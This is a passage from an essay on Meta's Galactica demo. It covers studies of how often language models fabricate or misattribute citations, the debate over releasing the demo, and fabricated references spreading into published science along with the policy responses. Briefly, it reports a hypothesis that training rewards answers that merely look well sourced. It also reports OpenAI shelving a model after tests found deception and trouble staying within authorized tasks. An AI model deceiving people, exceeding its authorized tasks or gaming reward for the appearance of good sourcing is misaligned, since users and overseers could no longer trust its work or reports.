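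Naboulsi hypothesizes that training rewards answers that look well sourced because checking the sources takes a lot of work. The evidence is mixed. He predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions that most invited it, but it did not, and the models may have been following the instruction to provide references. He concludes that the cause is unproven. The low fabrication rate for base models is weak evidence in Galactica's favor, because an ordinary base model may offer few references of any kind, whereas the Galactica team trained theirs to write one whenever a citation token appeared.

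Models without retrieval, which means looking up stored documents and giving them to the model, still fabricate citations, at rates that vary widely. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that 55% of references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist. *OpenScholar* (2024), which presented a retrieval system for scientific literature, reported that without retrieval GPT-4o made up 78.7% of its references in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine. The two studies used different requests, so the figures do not mean that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4.

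More recent tests are no more consistent. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models, most of them small or no longer new. The share of references that could not be matched to a real work ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are somewhat too high, since a second check of 75 unmatched references found that 8 were real. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for references on the intensive care of brain injuries and told them not to make any up. The share that did not exist was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. With only 100 references per model in one medical field, the ranking may not hold elsewhere, but the results show that a better model than Galactica does not cure the problem by itself.

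Comparing models does help. Naser found that when at least three of them named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time.

### Looking things up

Retrieval is the most direct remedy for fabricated citations. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged a "strong case" for it but wanted to see how well a model could do using only its weights.

Retrieval works only if the reference comes from the retrieved document. In *GhostCite* (2026), a test of 13 models, online search had no consistent effect on the rate of invalid citations. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) suggests one reason: a model connected to a database may still corrupt a reference's details while processing the search results. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every chat tool except OpenEvidence returned fabricated citations. The authors suspect that OpenEvidence may take its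 references from a search of medical collections instead of having the model write them. That design is safer because the model cannot make up a reference if ordinary software copies each one from a reliable database.

Even when a cited paper exists, it may not support the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cited a real paper on a test called SimpleQA and said the test covered time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues asked several models deliberately hard questions and counted a claim as hallucinated if either the reference or the content was wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of its claims without web search and about 30% with it.

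Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, compared 761,495 citations produced by ten models with web search to the cited pages. In 30.6% of cases, the page did not support what the model had written, or the model had distorted the page's content. Claude Haiku had the lowest rate, 12.3%. GPT-5's rate was 42.3%, although it was much better at choosing suitable sources. The researchers could check only pages they could download, so these figures exclude links to nonexistent pages.

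Catching this error takes a checker that reads the source, which is close to the verification layer Taylor and colleagues called for in 2022. Fan and colleagues built an automatic checker that agreed with human reviewers 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. A checker like this can also catch false statements in the text, as long as the model has to give a source for each one.

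False premises are harder to deal with. Retrieval may turn up papers on the dangers of swallowing glass, but the model must then use them to contradict the user, and a base model has not been trained to do that. The nearest measurement comes from Naboulsi, who included 300 questions for which no correct citation existed. When the prompt allowed the models to decline, they almost never did. These were open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better.

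A model should not refuse every request with a false premise either. Taylor told Lambert that he enjoyed some of the stranger requests to the demo, including one for a theorem on finding a girlfriend. A useful model should be able to write that theorem and still object to a paper recommending crushed glass, so it needs a way to tell when a user is joking.

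## Whether releasing the demo was the mistake

The Galactica team could have prevented some of the invented references before launch, for example by searching for each title. Critics think a company should do such work before releasing a model publicly. Defenders reply that a small team finds out what needs fixing by releasing a public demo.

### The case for an open demo

Outsiders found Galactica's faults quickly. In two days they tried it on astronomy, computer vision, digital culture and many other subjects, which eight people at Meta could not have done alone. They also published what they found, while a company that tests a model privately can keep the results to itself.

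In a 2023 post that Willison reproduced, Taylor explained why the team released the demo. The team had made a "good faith" assumption that it could share the base model, "warts and all", with four disclaimers about hallucination, so that people could see what the model could do. It also wanted to learn what scientists would ask a language model, because real queries are useful for further training, which Galactica had not yet had.

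The team also had a competitive reason to release the demo. Taylor told Lambert that language models were not a priority at Meta, while OpenAI had perhaps 200 people and worked on little else. His team could have waited for OpenAI and followed with an open version, but it wanted to be first. He said a demo might be premature but would bring in a lot of information fast.

LeCun defended the demo by pointing out that people had worried about the misuse of language models and it largely hadn't happened, according to Andrew Ng (2022) in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. Lambert thinks the backlash was overblown and attributes it partly to timing, since developers and the public had not yet settled on what a language model demo should look like. He also thinks the episode probably taught Meta something it needed to learn about language models.

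LeCun was right about the lack of misuse up to then, but it was weak evidence about what would happen once many people used language models, because far fewer did in 2022 than do now. Lambert's point is fair, since the team had few examples to follow. But the team didn't need a norm to know that the model made things up, because it had warned of this in its own model card.

### The case for testing first

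Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, supported the researchers and asked people to treat them with more respect, but he would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo. He wrote that nobody had a good way to weigh Galactica's benefits against its harms, and he saw both exciting uses and a risk of large-scale fakery. He suggested limited-access trials to find out whether the tool was useful to people outside Meta and how to reduce the harm.

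The Algorithmic Bridge, whose author had tried the demo, was harsher, arguing that a limitations section does not make up for careless testing or overclaiming. He wrote that a plane is a fine piece of technology, but that engineers who said it could reach the Moon would deserve criticism.

I think a limited trial would have provided most of what the defenders valued. A few dozen scientists asking about their own fields would soon have run into errors like the wrong date for Leonard Schiff's doctorate, and the team would have learned from their queries what scientists want. Researchers with the right hardware could have examined the public weights in the meantime. Testing would have been somewhat less broad, since many who tested the demo could not have run the model themselves. The trial would also have taken time the team felt it didn't have.

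### What Taylor and Pineau conceded

Taylor has since accepted much of this. He admitted in the 2023 post that the demo went out without checks, and said that other language model teams were about ten times as large. His team had known what the criticisms might be, but "lost sight of the obvious" under its workload. He called the demo a free goal for journalists, who he said queried it outside its domain, and said the team should have known better. His complaint about out-of-domain queries fits the crushed-glass papers, but not Ernest Davis's queries about gravity and Venus, which were well within the domain of a model for science. Taylor told Lambert that the team probably took a lot more risk than it should have.

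Pineau conceded to VentureBeat that the gap between what people expected and what the research could do was too big, and that Meta had released Galactica without a responsible use guide, which it had since learned to provide. Today, she said, "we would just manage the release". A guide alone would probably have changed little, because the site already carried a warning in capital letters to check the output. Managing the release could have changed more, depending on what she meant by it.

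Neither Taylor nor Pineau said that Meta should have withheld the model. Taylor regretted the missing checks, and Pineau regretted the misjudged expectations. Meta could have addressed both problems and still released the weights and the paper.

### The comparison with ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 15 days after Galactica. ChatGPT also gave fluent, confident answers that were false, yet VentureBeat reported an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Defenders of Galactica can fairly ask why the public forgave one model and not the other. The two launches differed in at least five ways.

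| | Galactica | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Base model | Further training, including RLHF |
| Interface | A text box for requests such as article titles | A conversation |
| Claims | Warnings on the site, but LeCun said it would generate a paper with relevant references | OpenAI's announcement acknowledged false answers and called the problem "challenging" to fix |
| Subject | Science | Almost anything |
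| Company | Meta, which many people distrusted | OpenAI, which had less of a public reputation to overcome |

Taylor has given more than one account of which difference mattered. In 2024 he told Lambert that he was not sure RLHF would have helped, given that the model came from Meta. He said that people still had the 2016 US election in mind, and that the breakthrough was always going to come from a company with less baggage. He also thought the chat interface was a big part of ChatGPT's success. Galactica could be awkward to use. Lambert recalled that a plain request for a poem about a sad goldfish would fail, but the same request formatted as a heading worked well.

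By 2026 Taylor put more weight on training. In his AI Engineer talk he described the two launches as a kind of natural experiment showing the value of reinforcement learning, though he added that the association with Meta hadn't helped.

In a natural experiment, events happen to change one thing and leave the rest much the same. Here everything in the table changed at once, and there was only one launch of each kind, so nobody can tell which difference decided the outcome. The conference's written summary of the talk also says that this was not a controlled comparison. Besides, the outcomes were partly the companies' choices. Meta took its demo down after two days and OpenAI left ChatGPT up, so nobody knows how many scientists would have been using Galactica a month later.

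Taylor's talk included better evidence for further training. Earlier in 2022, OpenAI had reported on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further, partly with RLHF. Human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Taylor said his team should perhaps have paid closer attention. But the judges were rating which answer they liked better, not checking whether it was true. Such training might have taught Galactica to refuse to write a paper on eating glass, but it could not be relied on to correct Schiff's dates.

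Ng, like Taylor, thought reputation mattered. He pointed to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that drew little criticism even though Stability AI, a little-known company, had released it with few safeguards. He didn't think this double standard was unfair, because a company's track record matters and large companies can push a product to far more people. The subject probably mattered too. Taylor told Lambert that people compare language models with search, where accuracy comes first, but that the models give up some accuracy for synthesis and creativity. That makes them less suitable for someone who wants a reference, and Meta had advertised references as part of what Galactica offered.

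### From Llama to Meta's current releases

The episode most clearly affected Llama, which Meta released on 24 February 2023. Anyone could download Galactica's weights, but researchers had to fill out a form to get Llama's, and LeCun said the reason was Galactica's hostile reception. Pineau also said Meta had applied the lessons of Galactica to its next generation of models.

The restriction lasted about a week before someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

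The form was an odd remedy because it controlled access to weights, while most critics of Galactica had objected to the public demo and to what Meta said about it. Llama's warmer reception doesn't show that the form worked either, since ChatGPT had made language models familiar by then. Pineau said that hallucinations, which had surprised people in 2022, would hardly have been news a year later. Taylor credited Llama's success to a strategy of coming second and being open.

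Meta now releases some models through a controlled service and others as weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes a model offered in July 2026 through its API, which lets developers use a model without holding the weights. A smaller open model followed in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). In October, Meta released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, almost seven times as many as Galactica, and presented it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). These releases came four years after Galactica, and tracing them back to it would be guesswork.

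In contrast to Meta's launch of Galactica, OpenAI in September 2026 shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reported problems, deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks, were not the ones that worried Galactica's critics. But OpenAI tested the model before deciding whether to release it, as Ng had wanted Meta to do.

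### False references in published papers

Michael Black had predicted that generated text would slip into the scientific literature, that real researchers would get credit for papers they never wrote, and that other authors would copy the false references. By 2026 there was good evidence on all three.

The largest study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles. The researchers looked up each title in two large indexes, set aside references to non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for what remained. Because some real works always fail such a search, they measured the failure rate before language models came into wide use and attributed only the increase since then to hallucination.

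By August 2025 the increase amounted to 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have taken in 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few, mixed in with real references. This suggests that the main source was many authors accepting a model's suggestions without checking them all, rather than a handful of fraudsters.

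Reviewers and moderators missed most of the nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao's team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the false references were still there.

Black's prediction about credit has partly come true. The names in false references were less likely than usual to match a real researcher. When they did match, the researchers had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references, so the undeserved credit tends to go to already prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of nonexistent works that had already appeared in other papers' reference lists. Some authors may have copied them, as Black expected, but a model could also have suggested the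 same invented title to several people.

A second audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found a similar trend at a much lower level. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reported that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated citation in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) puts the total at 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 papers. That is about one in 24,000 of the references checked over three years, compared with Zhao and colleagues' figure of about one in 370 for PubMed Central in August 2025.

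The different periods explain only part of the gap. Topaz's group checked only references with a PubMed identification number and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented paper has no number of its own, so the excluded references probably included many of the fabricated ones. Zhao and colleagues' estimate assumes that the ordinary failure rate has stayed the same since 2022. The exact level is therefore uncertain, although the rise is well established.

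Computer scientists have found the same thing at their own conferences, this time by checking individual references:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, used software to flag suspicious references in 17,842 papers from three series of language-processing conferences, then checked the flagged papers by hand. They found false references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59%.
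- GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Its staff confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, each of which had gone past three to five reviewers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).
- At the main conference on computing education, the count went from 3 false references in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026, as *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reported.

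Galactica could have contributed almost nothing to this. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share of untraceable references was fairly stable through late 2022 and began to rise most steeply in mid-2024, about a year and a half after Meta took the demo down. By then, scientists were using later and far more popular models. Fields whose papers showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more false references.

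Black was therefore right about the danger, and taking down one demo did not avert it. Most of the later models had the further training that Galactica lacked, and OpenAI had said from the start that ChatGPT sometimes gave false answers. Some authors still pasted in the references these models gave them. This counts against both the Galactica team's reliance on disclaimers and the idea that RLHF and a more modest announcement would have met Black's objection.

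### How arXiv, conferences and journals responded

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year, as Gault (2026) recounts. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, because too many were low-effort AI text. In January 2026 it began to require that new authors get an endorsement from an established one. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, and in October it limited each author to two submissions a month.

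The ban applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as a nonexistent reference, that authors did not check what a model wrote. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, argued that in such a case "we can't trust anything in the paper", according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. After the year is up, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's work before arXiv will take it, as Tay notes.

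The monthly limit is meant to address the volume of submissions. arXiv, whose moderators are volunteers, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The limit has not yet reduced the total. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,000 new papers in October, the month the limit took effect.

Conferences disagree about how severely to punish an author for one false reference. The chairs of ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, after software flagged references and senior organizers confirmed that the cited works did not exist. Under the ACL statement, a made-up reference is a breach of ethics whether a person or a model produced it, and the authors had to resubmit through the normal process. Some journals go further. Yue (2026), in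 *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*, a Chinese news report on journals' new AI rules, describes an engineering journal that will retract published papers and refuse the authors' work for three to five years, or permanently. The journal's definition of a forged reference also covers real papers that an author deliberately misrepresents.

Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic penalties because an author may have copied a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model. They would rather give authors a tool to check references before submission. In *machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2026) asked what a single false reference implies about the rest of a paper, and whether NeurIPS should retract the affected papers or let authors correct them. Dietterich's inference seems too strong for one bad entry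 in a list of forty, and much more reasonable for several. But an author who has read a cited paper already knows it exists, and checking takes only a minute or two.
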